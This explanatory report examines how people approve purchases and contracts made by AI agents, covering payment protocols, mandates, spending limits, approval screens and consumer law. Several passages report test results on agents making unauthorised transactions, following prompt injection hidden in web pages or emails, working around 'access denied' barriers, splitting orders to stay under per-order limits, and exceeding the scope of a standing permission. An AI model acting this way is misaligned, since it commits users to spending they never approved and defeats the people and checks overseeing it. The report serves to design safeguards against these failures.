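# Human approval of financial commitments made by AI agents

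## What does an AI agent commit its user to, and where does approval come in?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as answering questions. With access to a browser or an email account, it can compare products, fill in an order form, bargain with a supplier and pay. Most of this work has no effect on anyone's finances, but some of it leaves the person or firm using the agent owing money. The usual safeguard is for a person to review the deal and approve or reject it before the agent commits to it.

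Some of the newest consumer products require the user to approve every purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November 2026, for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with something like a fingerprint or a face scan, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026). Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a similar process for Link, the consumer wallet of the payments company Stripe. The agent sends a "spend request", which the person has to approve before the agent receives any means of payment. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa also expects people to approve most agent purchases at first.

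### What counts as a financial commitment

A financial commitment is an act by an agent that obliges its user to give up money or goods. For a buyer, the simplest example is an order for goods. A subscription obliges the user to make a series of payments, and often a further series if nobody cancels in time. An agent can also bind a firm without using a checkout page, by replying to a supplier's email to accept a quoted price and terms, and the invoice may arrive weeks later. Searching, comparing, asking for a quote and filling a basket are not commitments, but signing up for a free trial is one if the trial automatically becomes a paid plan.

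Agents also work for sellers. An agent that answers a shop's customers may promise a 10% discount, a refund or delivery by Friday, each of which costs the shop money if it has to keep the promise. The agent doesn't need a card to make these promises, so a card spending limit won't prevent them.

Less has been worked out for the seller's side. For example, the *Glossary* of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification for purchases by agents, allows for an AI agent that represents the seller and negotiates the cart. But the only approval screen among the five roles in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is the buyer's, so a shop manager has no equivalent screen for approving a discount.

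An agent can also commit its user by changing an existing contract. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, covers systems that modify or terminate contracts as well as those that generate offers or acceptances. For example, an agent makes a financial commitment when it adds ten users to a firm's existing subscription, even though people wouldn't usually call that shopping.

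### A worked example: 25 software seats

In this invented example, a firm asks its agent to find software for a team. The agent finds a 12-month subscription for 25 seats (a seat is a licence for one user) at $40 per seat per month, which comes to $1,000 a month, or $12,000 for the year. The subscription then renews automatically for another 12 months, at a price up to 7% higher, unless the firm gives 30 days' notice to cancel.

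With the full increase, the second year costs $12,840. A manager who glances at "$40" and approves has committed the firm to $12,000, or as much as $24,840 if nobody remembers the notice date.

### From instruction to delivery

The purchase runs through eight steps.

1. **Instruction.** An employee tells the agent what the team needs. The instruction is in ordinary language and leaves a lot open. It might give a budget and a number of users and not mention renewal at all.
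2. **Search.** The agent compares suppliers and puts together a basket or obtains a quote. In AP2's version of this step the merchant signs the finished cart, AP2 explains, to signal that it will fulfil it. The buyer owes nothing yet.
3. **Proposal.** The agent puts one specific deal before a person: the items, the price, the terms and the counterparty, meaning the legal person on the other side of the deal. ChatGPT Wallet shows the merchant, the selected items, the total and the card, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026).
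4. **Approval.** A person, the approver, decides whether the agent may enter into that deal. In a firm this may well be somebody other than the employee who asked for the software. AP2 requires a trusted surface for the step: a screen run by ordinary, predictable code and not by a language model.
5. **Acceptance of the contract.** One side makes an offer and the other accepts it, which is how Business Companion, a guidance site for British traders, describes the forming of a contract. For the software seats, the agent might tick a box on the supplier's website or reply to a quote.
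6. **Release of the payment credential.** The wallet or card network gives the agent a card number or token to pay with.
7. **Payment.** The supplier, or the company that processes its payments, charges the credential. The bank can still refuse, or ask the cardholder for a further check.
8. **Delivery.** The supplier opens the 25 accounts. With a subscription, payment and delivery now repeat on their own, and no one has to approve anything again for the contract to continue.

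The first four steps come in this order whenever a person approves the exact deal. The order of the last four can vary. Under its Global Store terms, Amazon treats a customer's order as an offer and accepts it only when it dispatches the goods, so the contract forms after both the approval and the order. A supplier that sends invoices may deliver the software a month before the customer pays.

Approval has to come before the first step that binds the user, and that step is often the contract, which comes before payment. If an agent accepts a supplier's $12,000 quote on Monday and the manager first hears of it from a payment request on Friday, she can decline the payment, but the firm may still owe the money.

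### Four acts behind one button

AP2's documentation begins by observing that payment systems assume a human "directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website". A shopper who clicks "buy" does four things almost at once: she decides that she wants the deal, shows who she is by logging in or typing her card details, accepts the seller's terms, and starts a payment. These are separate acts, but the distinction rarely matters when one person does them all within a minute or so. When an agent is involved, different people, programs and companies may carry them out at different times.

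| Act | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether a person wants this deal | The manager says yes to 25 seats for a year, with the renewal clause |
| Authentication | Whether it is really that person | The manager's fingerprint matches |
| Contract | Whether both sides have agreed to the terms | The agent accepts the supplier's terms and the supplier confirms |
| Payment | Whether money moves | The supplier charges the card |

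Any of these can happen without the others. A fingerprint shows that the manager was holding the phone, but not that she read the renewal clause, or even that the screen showed it to her. An approval may also not lead to a contract. CIOL points out that users of ChatGPT Wallet still need the merchant's confirmation that the order has gone through. Constantin reports OpenAI's warning that some websites will block its agents and that fraud systems will decline some legitimate purchases.

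An agent may accept a contract that its user has not approved. In *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, Earp-Thomas (2026) considers an agent that clicks "I agree" on a website its user has never visited. He leaves open whether the click binds the user, and advises merchants to make sure that a human is agreeing or that the user has expressly authorised the agent to accept the terms. When a wallet screen shows only the items, the total and the card, the user is being asked to approve a price, not to authorise the agent to accept several pages of supplier's terms.

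"Authentication" can also refer to checking the agent's identity. Earp-Thomas, who writes for a law firm, uses the word to mean establishing that the agent is valid and belongs to the person or company it claims to act for. Authorisation concerns whether the user has empowered the agent to make this type of purchase, this often, for this amount, so an agent can pass the identity check and still order the wrong software.

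### Hashes, signatures, mandates and payment credentials

When the four acts happen separately, they have to be linked. The supplier needs to know that the deal it is about to fulfil is the one the manager approved, and the card network needs to know that the charge belongs to that deal. Payment designs make these links with a few standard tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a document. According to a definition collected by NIST, the US standards institute, the same document always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Suppose the manager approves a document with a 7% cap on the renewal price, and the supplier later produces a version with a 9% cap. The two texts differ by one character, but their hashes look nothing alike, so a computer can detect the switch without understanding either text. Comparing the hashes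 doesn't show how much the change matters, though, because correcting a comma alters the hash as completely as doubling a price.

A signer creates a digital signature by running a calculation on a document, usually on its hash, with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature protects authenticity and integrity and provides non-repudiation. This means that it shows whose key signed the document and that nothing has changed since, and it makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. It doesn't keep the document secret or show that the signer understood it.

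A mandate puts the two together. It is a digitally signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. AP2 uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. UCP, a related protocol for online checkouts, describes the first as protecting the business and the second as protecting the funds. AP2's *Flow Examples* show how they fit. For the software seats it would go roughly like this:

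- The supplier signs a file, the checkout, that sets out what it is selling.
- The manager sees the deal on the trusted surface, passes a fingerprint check and approves. The trusted surface then signs both mandates, and the hash of the supplier's file links them to each other.
- The payment mandate goes to the wallet provider, which checks it and creates a payment token.
- The token and the purchase mandate go to the supplier, which compares the mandate with the cart as it now stands. If the cart has grown to 30 seats, the hash no longer matches and the supplier has to reject the mandate with an error.
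- The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same checkout, and signed receipts go back to the agent.

The hash protects only what is in the supplier's file. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to other specifications, so if the renewal clause appears only on a separate web page, the hash does not cover it.

A payment credential is the card number or token the agent pays with. ChatGPT Wallet uses one with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card. Hill writes that Link can issue a single-use card and can limit a credential by amount, currency and merchant.

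These limits are useful, but they only restrict payments. A card capped at $12,000 would stop the supplier from charging $13,000, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from accepting a contract with 90 days' notice instead of 30. If the supplier bills monthly, a single-use card would cover the first $1,000 charge and then stop working, with eleven months left on the contract.

### Approving one deal, or setting limits and leaving

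So far the manager has seen the exact deal. She could instead have set limits and let the agent buy without her. AP2 gives two examples of such instructions: buy these shoes when the price drops below $100, and buy two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000.

In AP2, a closed mandate names one exact deal, while an open mandate states the user's conditions before there is a specific cart. To get an open mandate, the agent must first repeat back to the user what it is supposed to buy. The user confirms with a fingerprint or similar method, the trusted surface signs the open mandate, and the user leaves. When the agent later finds something that appears to fit, it writes a closed mandate and signs it with its own key. The merchant receives both mandates and checks the finished deal against the user's conditions.

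AP2 uses the word "approving" for both cases, but they differ enough to need separate names. An approval is a person's recorded decision on one specific proposal. A standing permission is authority given in advance for any deal within set limits. Suppose the firm's open mandate reads "software for 25 people, at most $45 per seat per month". The $40 offer satisfies it, but so would a $44 offer from a different supplier on a three-year contract. The manager has decided only the number of seats and the maximum price, because the mandate sets no other conditions.

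Standing permissions are already in use. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. For firms, Mastercard has a product that lets a business define what its agents may buy and how much they may spend, and has completed a pilot in Singapore, The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports. OpenAI and Stripe plan to add similar limits to their wallets. Consumers seem less keen so far. In a survey by the identity-software company Okta, which Digiday cites, 67% said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, though many respondents have presumably never tried such a service.

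A purchase can also switch from one kind to the other partway through. If the merchant is unsure it can meet the user's conditions, for instance because the request names no specific product, AP2 lets it return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact deal.

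## Which commitments should wait for a person?

The case for human approval of a purchase is strongest when a mistake would be expensive and hard to undo. OpenAI used roughly these two tests for Operator, the web-browsing agent it launched in January 2025. According to the *Operator System Card*, the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the result could be reversed. In one of the card's examples, an agent can search for shoes and open the shop's checkout page without causing trouble, but buying the wrong pair would inconvenience the user, so OpenAI required safeguards for completing a purchase.

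Most people would want to review a $12,000 software contract but wouldn't want a message about a $3 bus ticket. It is harder to decide which commitments in between should wait for a person, and to deal with agents that don't stop when they should.

### When do agents ask now?

*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes a copy of Operator's instructions that Johann Rehberger obtained. The agent had to ask for final confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects, such as submitting a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart. This simple rule works for an ordinary online order, because adding items to a cart doesn't commit anyone to buying them.

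Operator later became part of ChatGPT agent, which, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, is no longer available either. Its replacement, ChatGPT Work, has a browser that runs on a remote computer and can keep working while the user is away. Under the broader rule in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent should ask in the chat before it does anything that the user would struggle to undo or that would bind her financially, legally or in some other practical way. OpenAI's examples are bookings and payments. On a natural reading, the rule also covers a free trial that turns into a paid plan, or a quote accepted through a web form, even though no money moves that day.

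An earlier, stricter edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out payments altogether. If a website required one, the agent stopped and the user had to finish the purchase.

Permission to visit a website doesn't count as approval of a purchase there. OpenAI lets users give the agent access to every website without asking each time (it recommends against this), but the agent should still ask before it pays. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, instructions from a website cannot authorise sensitive actions, including purchases. If a supplier's page contains a line saying that the customer has already agreed to the order, the agent should ignore it.

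Stripe's Link wallet required approval of every purchase when it launched in April 2026, but its current policy is less clear. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* describes a choice between approving the amount of each purchase and approving a budget that the agent then spends. But Link's FAQ still says that each purchase requires a passkey, fingerprint or face scan. The FAQ may be out of date, or the budget option may not have reached everyone yet. Anyone connecting an agent to Link should find out which rule applies before relying on Link to ask for approval of each purchase.

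The two products also differ in what makes the agent stop. In ChatGPT's browser, the model has to detect that it is about to make a commitment and then pause. Link withholds the card until the user approves, so an agent that does not ask for approval cannot pay.

This is a much firmer barrier, but it only protects purchases made through Link. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps the user signed in to websites for later tasks, so if one of those accounts has a saved card, the agent may be able to order without using a wallet.

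### How reliably do they ask?

OpenAI has published two sets of measurements that give rather different impressions. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether models ask for confirmation while operating a computer. On financial transactions, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, scored 0.98, and four earlier models scored 0.99 or 1.00. The card doesn't define the score or give the number of cases. If the score is the share of cases in which the model asked as it should, Sol failed in about one case in fifty.

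The later tests are deliberately harder. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated, and many of the resources looked alike, although every task had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. These are the rates of unauthorised transactions:

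| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The written policy cut Sol's rate by about four fifths. Without the policy, Astra behaved much better than Sol, and it gained less from the policy. Users get the policy by default, and with it the four models' rates are fairly close. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these rates, so the small gap between Terra and Astra may be due to chance.

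These results don't measure how often an agent buys something without permission in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around situations likely to cause trouble. But 4.3% is a lot for a model explicitly told to ask. A firm that wants a person to see every purchase over $500 would be unwise to rely on instructions to the agent.

An agent may also fail to ask because somebody has tricked it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, evaluated Astra on 1,810 of them. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% when the attacker has 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for Sol. These rates cover data theft and sabotage as well as unauthorised payments.

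One response is to have a second model check the first. OpenAI does this with Auto-review, which inspects certain actions before they happen and can block them. OpenAI adapted it for "dots", its always-on agents, and tested it on several kinds of forbidden action, including financial commitments, which it defined for this test as spending money or entering agreements without sufficient approval.

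To create the test cases, OpenAI had Astra edit records of its employees' sessions with dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the part of a message that gave permission. There were 30 cases for each category. The reviewer generally did well, but was slightly weaker at judging whether the user had authorised the action at all. This weakness matters because employees often give instructions like "sort out some software for the new team", which could mean either "find some" or "buy some".

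### Is the interruption worth it?

Asking for confirmation also has drawbacks. When Operator launched, Futurism complained that stopping for confirmation undermines the premise of an agent that acts on the user's behalf. SAP's *Confirmation Step*, a design guide for the company's business assistant Joule, recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions but advises against it for anything the user can easily undo. It also advises against overloading people with confirmations.

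A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, is to ask if

**chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the person catches it > cost of asking.**

Suppose the agent gets 2% of purchases wrong, a wrong purchase loses $500, and a human reviewer would catch half of the errors. Asking for approval then saves an average of 0.02 × $500 × 0.5 = $5 per purchase. If the review takes two minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $1, so the agent should ask. If a wrong purchase would lose only $20, asking saves an average of $0.20, which is less than the review costs. At these rates, the agent should ask when a wrong purchase would lose more than $100.

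The loss is often very different from the price. If a shop collects unwanted goods and refunds them in full, a mistaken $500 order might cost only $30 in wasted time, and asking would save $0.30. A free trial that turns into a year of software at $40 a month would cost $480. If the 25 software seats turned out to be completely useless, the firm would lose $12,000, so by the rule asking would save 0.02 × $12,000 × 0.5 = $120. That would pay for four hours of review at $30 an hour, which is enough to read the contract.

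The result also depends heavily on how well the reviewer catches errors. If she would catch only one in ten, asking her about the $500 purchase saves $1, which is what asking costs. A review by someone who can't tell whether the deal is right may be worth nothing, and if she learns to tap "approve" just to dismiss requests, she may give later ones even less attention.

Some errors repeat. An agent that misunderstands which printer paper the office uses might order the wrong kind every week, at $20 a time, which comes to $1,040 over a year. On that reckoning, asking about the first order saves about $10, but asking about each later order wouldn't be worthwhile. So it makes sense for an agent to ask the first time it buys something or uses a supplier, and less often after that.

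Waiting for approval can also make the user miss a deal, such as when concert tickets sell out before the agent gets an answer. Counting only the two minutes of review leaves out this loss. A fuller version of the rule would add the chance of losing the deal, multiplied by the deal's value, to the cost of asking.

The error rate is the weakest part of the rule because hardly anyone has a reliable figure for their own agent. OpenAI's test results can't be used instead, because the test cases were deliberately chosen to be difficult. The rule also doesn't account for deliberate deception, so a dishonest seller who knows that agents ask for approval above $100 can charge $95 to avoid review.

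### Setting limits in advance

In practice people don't do this calculation for each purchase. They give the agent a standing permission instead. Its limits can apply to the amount, the seller, the category of goods or the period, and each leaves something out:

| Limit | Example | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most $500 per order | A cheap subscription that runs for years |
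| Seller | Only three named suppliers | An expensive extra from one of the three |
| Category | Office supplies and software | The wrong software |
| Period | At most $2,000 a month | One bad order that uses up the whole month's budget |

Combining the limits helps, because a purchase then has to pass all of them.

Firms commonly set limits of this kind for their employees. Suppose that in the firm buying software, a team leader can approve purchases up to $5,000 and anything larger goes to a manager. The firm could add a lower limit for the agent, say $500. It must then decide which figure to compare with the limits. The supplier's first monthly invoice is for $1,000, which the team leader could approve, but the firm is committing to $12,000. If the firm counts only the next payment, nearly every subscription will seem small. The sensible figure is the total the firm must pay before it can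 get out of the contract, so this $12,000 purchase goes to the manager.

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, which dates from June 2026, lets a firm limit what its agents may buy. According to The Paypers, it enforces those limits at the point of payment. In the Singapore pilot, an agent used it to buy digital services through the payment platform Antom. The article gives no figures, such as how many purchases the system refused.

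Some crypto wallets have a similar arrangement. Base, a blockchain network, lets a user sign a permission once, and a chosen program can then move money within set limits without further prompts. Base's suggested uses include subscription renewals, algorithmic trading and automated payouts. A person could hardly approve each trade in an algorithmic strategy, so for some of these uses the only alternative to a standing permission is not using an agent.

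ChatGPT's permissions for connected apps are based on risk instead of price. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user can allow an action once, allow future low-risk actions as well, or in some cases always allow supported actions. Users in employer-managed workspaces don't get the "always allow" option, but their administrators can choose "allow all actions" for some apps. A firm that wants to treat a $50 purchase differently from a $5,000 one will also need a spending limit.

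Sellers need standing permissions too. A shop might let its customer-service agent give discounts of up to 10% and refunds of up to $50, with a combined limit of $1,000 a month. The shop could make the agent request each discount code from ordinary software that checks these limits. But neither that software nor a card limit can stop the agent from promising a discount in a chat message, so the shop would also have to check the agent's messages before they go out.

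A standing permission also has to apply only to the job it was meant for. OpenAI tested this by giving dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without anyone saying so. Testers flagged 8.6% of runs for moderately exceeding the intended scope when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe, and OpenAI's examples involve actions like editing a shared document, not spending money. Still, it would be safer to record a permission to buy software in a system outside the model than to rely on a conversation from last week.

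### Why limits have to be cumulative

A limit on each order is easy to get around. One seat of the software costs $480 for the year ($40 × 12). If the firm's agent may spend up to $500 per order without asking, it needs approval for a single order of 25 seats, but it can place 25 one-seat orders without approval and commit the firm to the same $12,000.

An agent may split a large order into small ones without trying to evade the limit, because the large order fails and the small ones succeed. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the agent's total commitments over some period, as well as to each one.

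Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, describes limits that work this way. An agent can look up a Link user's limits per transaction, per day and per thirty days, each with the amount used and the amount remaining. The thirty-day limit matters because an agent could otherwise get around the daily limit by dividing a large purchase over a week. These limits are separate from any budget the user chooses. According to Link's FAQ, the spending limit depends on the user's purchase behaviour and on the agent, and can't be increased.

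Keeping a running total is harder when several companies are involved. Suppose a household lets its agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The agent places orders for $95, $88 and $72, and a fourth order for $60 would bring the total from $255 to $315. The fourth order is the smallest and looks normal on its own, so only someone who knows about the other three can see that it would put the household over budget.

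If the agent used two supermarkets and two cards, neither supermarket and neither bank has the full total. The agent has the total, but the limit exists partly to protect against the agent's mistakes. A signed mandate alone doesn't solve this, because the signature shows that the household agreed to $300 a month and is just as valid after the agent has spent $255.

EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework on 1 September 2026 that introduces a shared layer called "Intent Services". The companies involved in a payment could use it before, during and after a transaction to register, look up and manage what the consumer has authorised. EMVCo focuses on cases where authority has to last over time, including recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, because these may need a record that all the participants can consult. It presents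 Intent Services as an addition to signed records of consumer authorisation, such as the Verifiable Intent system used with Mastercard's Agent Pay, not as a replacement for them.

For the groceries, the household's wallet might register the $300 budget, and each completed order would reduce what is left. When the agent tries to place the fourth order, for $60, the supermarket or the bank would check the record, find $45 remaining, and decline the order. If the household then got a $20 refund for a missing item, the remaining amount would rise to $65 and the order would fit within the budget.

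If two supermarkets check the record at the same moment, both will see $45 left, and two $40 orders would bring the total to $335. To prevent this, the service would have to reserve the money when the first order begins. EMVCo's framework is still a draft, open for public comment until 30 September, and EMVCo describes it as a foundation for "potential specification development". Until something like it is in use, the practical answer for a household or small firm is to put all of an agent's purchases through one wallet, which can track the total.

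### When a purchase falls outside the limits

A system that finds a purchase outside the limits can refuse it or ask the user to approve it. Asking is better for most purchases. For example, if a $60 grocery order would put a household $15 over its monthly budget, the household presumably still needs the groceries. The agent would pause, present the order as a specific proposal, and explain that it exceeds the budget by $15.

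The household can now approve this one order or raise the budget to, say, $350 a month. The wallet should keep these choices separate, so that someone who approves tonight's dinner doesn't also raise the agent's monthly budget without realizing it.

Stripe's system for increasing the amount of an approved purchase is a useful model. An agent sometimes learns the shipping cost or tax only after the user has approved a figure. Stripe requires the agent to submit the new total, not just the difference, and the user has to approve again before the card covers it. If Stripe can't increase the amount, the agent can still use the original approval for the original sum.

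Some spending limits should hold even when the user wants to approve the purchase. According to Link, a user who reaches its wallet's own spending limit can't override it and has to wait for it to reset. A firm may want limits that the usual approver can't override for its agent's largest purchases. If a $12,000 contract exceeds the team leader's authority, the request should go to the manager, not back to the team leader with a warning.

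An agent may also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested how its models respond to barriers they should respect, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The tests mostly involved low stakes and left out OpenAI's other safeguards, and the company doesn't describe any of the barriers as spending limits. But an agent that behaves the same way might well respond to a refused order for 25 seats by trying to order them one at a time. The purchasing system should therefore keep a record of refused orders and, for a while after each refusal, send similar orders from the same agent to a person.

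### Deals that nobody foresaw

The main objection to standing permissions is that the user must set the conditions before seeing the seller's offer. The manager who allows "software for 25 people, at most $45 per seat per month" has probably not thought about automatic renewal. If she had, she might have ruled it out, and the agent would have rejected an offer she would have been happy to accept with a reminder in her calendar. She could write more detailed conditions, such as a maximum renewal increase and a maximum notice period, but she would be doing much of the work of reviewing a contract without a contract to read.

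When a permission doesn't mention a term, it is safer for the agent to ask a person than to assume consent. An agent that assumes consent will accept any unusual clause as long as the price is acceptable. A firm could let its agent reorder things the firm has bought before, from suppliers it already uses, up to a monthly total. The agent would refer any purchase with a feature that the permission doesn't cover, such as a renewal clause or a minimum term, to a person.

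This default will produce some needless questions, particularly in the first few weeks, when nearly every supplier is new. It suits routine shopping well, because a weekly grocery order rarely contains surprises. It suits business software less well, because almost every contract has some unusual term, and a firm that buys a lot of software may have an agent that asks about most purchases. That is probably right for contracts the size of the 25 seats, since a few minutes of the manager's time are worth far less than $12,000.

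## What should the approval screen show?

A manager who spends a few minutes reviewing a purchase can prevent a $12,000 mistake only if the approval screen shows the facts that would reveal it. If the screen shows only "25 seats, $40", she may notice that the number of seats is wrong, but she can't tell that the contract renews automatically.

The specifications that agents use for shopping leave most of the approval screen's content to whoever builds it. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2026) points out that neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, specifies what evidence a person needs to approve an agent's action. Both protocols cover what the agent carries out and who authorised it.

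Some evidence suggests that the content of the screen matters a good deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, some of them in procurement. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the actions that broke instructions. Those who also saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who saw the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps as well approved 32.5%. Each group had only 20 people, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

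### What must a consumer see before ordering?

Consumer law offers a starting list. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, as published on EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's law database, contains more than twenty items of information that a trader must give before an online contract binds a consumer. Article 8(2) picks out a few that the trader must show clearly and prominently, directly before the consumer places the order:

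- the main characteristics of the goods or service
- the total price, with taxes, delivery and other charges
- how long the contract lasts or, if it extends automatically, the conditions for ending it
- the minimum period for which the consumer is bound

A 2024 directive, also on EUR-Lex, adds a label for goods whose producer offers a free durability guarantee of more than two years. EU countries have had to apply this addition since 27 September 2026. The order button must also say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear; otherwise, the consumer isn't bound.

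This list would leave two gaps on an agent's approval screen. First, the directive requires the trader to show a subscription's total cost per billing period, but doesn't expressly require the total over the minimum duration. A trader could show $1,000 a month and a 12-month minimum without stating that the buyer is committing to $12,000.

The list also omits the trader's name. A shopper on a seller's own website can usually see whose site it is, but someone approving an agent's purchase may be looking at a wallet app. Article 8(4) of the directive has another short list, for situations with little space or time to display information, which includes the trader's identity and any right to withdraw from the contract.

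The firm buying 25 software seats doesn't get this protection, because the rules apply to contracts between a consumer and a trader (European Commission, *About the directive*).

US federal law is less specific about what the buyer must see. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) covers "negative options", contracts that treat a consumer's silence as acceptance. Manatt's *Negative Option Rule Back in Focus as FTC Reopens Rulemaking* gives automatic renewal as a primary example. According to PolicyRisk's *FTC Cracks Down on Sneaky Subscriptions*, ROSCA requires an online seller to disclose all material terms before taking the consumer's billing details, obtain her express informed consent, and give her a simple way to stop the charges.

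In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ROSCA, tried to make the disclosure requirements more precise. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* lists the facts that sellers would have had to disclose: that charges recur until the consumer cancels, how much they are, the deadline for cancelling, and how to cancel. A federal appeals court threw out the amended rule in July 2025, largely on procedural grounds, according to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment on Updates to Negative Option Marketing Rule*. Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026) reports that the FTC started again in March 2026 with a request for public comment, an early step before it proposes the text of a rule. The FTC's list is still sensible for an approval screen, because a user who knows these facts can avoid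 an unwanted renewal.

When an agent handles checkout, a seller might disclose everything on a page that no person sees. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* advises merchants to make sure their terms reach the user before the agent completes the transaction.

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract an agent makes, only some, or none. For contracts they choose to confirm, the company that provides the agent would have to ensure that the agent shows them key information before they commit. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

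### Price

The most prominent price should be the total the user is committing to pay, including tax, delivery and fees. This lets the approver catch a cheap product with expensive extras. In one of Stripe's examples for developers, a pair of running shoes costs $120, but shipping brings the total to $131.

A breakdown of the total helps the manager catch anything the agent added without being asked. Suppose the software supplier's form includes premium support at $2 per seat per month, which adds $600 over the year. A manager who sees only "$12,600" might take the extra for tax, but she would be more likely to question a separate line reading "premium support, $600". *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents on tasks such as booking flights and ordering laptops, also has standing instructions that forbid the agent to buy extras the user didn't request and require it to report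 the name, the price and any extras.

The screen should also show whether the total is exact or a maximum. An agent that doesn't yet know the shipping cost might ask for "up to $150". If the approver takes this for the price, she won't object when the order rises from $131 to $149. The screen should therefore show both the expected price and the maximum. The Digital Fairness Act would similarly require companies to show the current and highest possible prices in online ticket queues, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026).

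The screen should show which currency the amount is in, because several countries use the dollar sign. Link is open to customers in the United States and Canada, and its requests are in US dollars unless the agent specifies another currency. If an agent left out the currency for a shop that charges in Canadian dollars, the user would see the wrong amount. Showing "US$" or "CA$" gives the user a chance to notice the mistake.

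For recurring payments, the screen needs to show the amount of each payment, how often it is due, and the total over the minimum term. The first two let the approver check whether the charge fits her monthly budget, and the total shows her how much she is committing. She also needs to know what an automatically renewing contract will cost if nobody cancels it.

The Consumer Rights Directive also requires traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, and the approval screen should show this notice. An approver who sees it might ask the agent to check what other sellers charge.

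### Terms

Each of the main contract terms can reveal a different mistake:

| Term | What the approver might catch |
|---|---|
| Duration | A three-year contract for a one-year project |
| Renewal | A second year that starts because nobody cancelled |
| Cancellation | A notice deadline that falls before the firm sets its next budget |
| Refunds and returns | A final sale of something she may need to send back |
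| Delivery | A birthday present that arrives after the birthday |
| Substitutions | A different product if the chosen one is out of stock |
| Penalties | A charge for leaving early or paying late |

Dates are more useful than notice periods. If the screen shows "30 days' notice", the manager has to find the start date and count back from the renewal, whereas she can put "cancel by 2 December 2027" straight into her calendar.

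The screen should keep cancellation separate from the right to withdraw. EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online contract without giving a reason. Under an amendment that has applied since 19 June 2026, they can do so through an online function with a button labelled "confirm withdrawal" or similar, according to the text on EU Monitor. A user who reads "you can cancel within 14 days" might think she can leave at any time, or that the contract will end by itself. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the Act would also require clear reminders before a free trial becomes a paid subscription. A reminder months later wouldn't help her decide whether to approve the trial in the first place.

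Some purchases meet every condition the user set and are still useless. Goodwin gives the example of a flight connection that leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The price, date and destination could all be correct, and she would see the problem only if the screen showed the length of the connection and the need to recheck bags.

Khan and Habiba describe a similar problem with pictures of clothes. A shopper may choose a jacket from a photograph and receive one made of a different material, because another seller uses the same photograph or sends a lookalike. They propose that a shopping system show what its evidence covers: the item in the picture, the seller's current product, a substitute, or unknown. They also propose that it check stock, delivery and return conditions before recommending a product. Khan and colleagues developed these principles while building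 a prototype shop and have planned experiments to test them, but have no results yet.

### Counterparty

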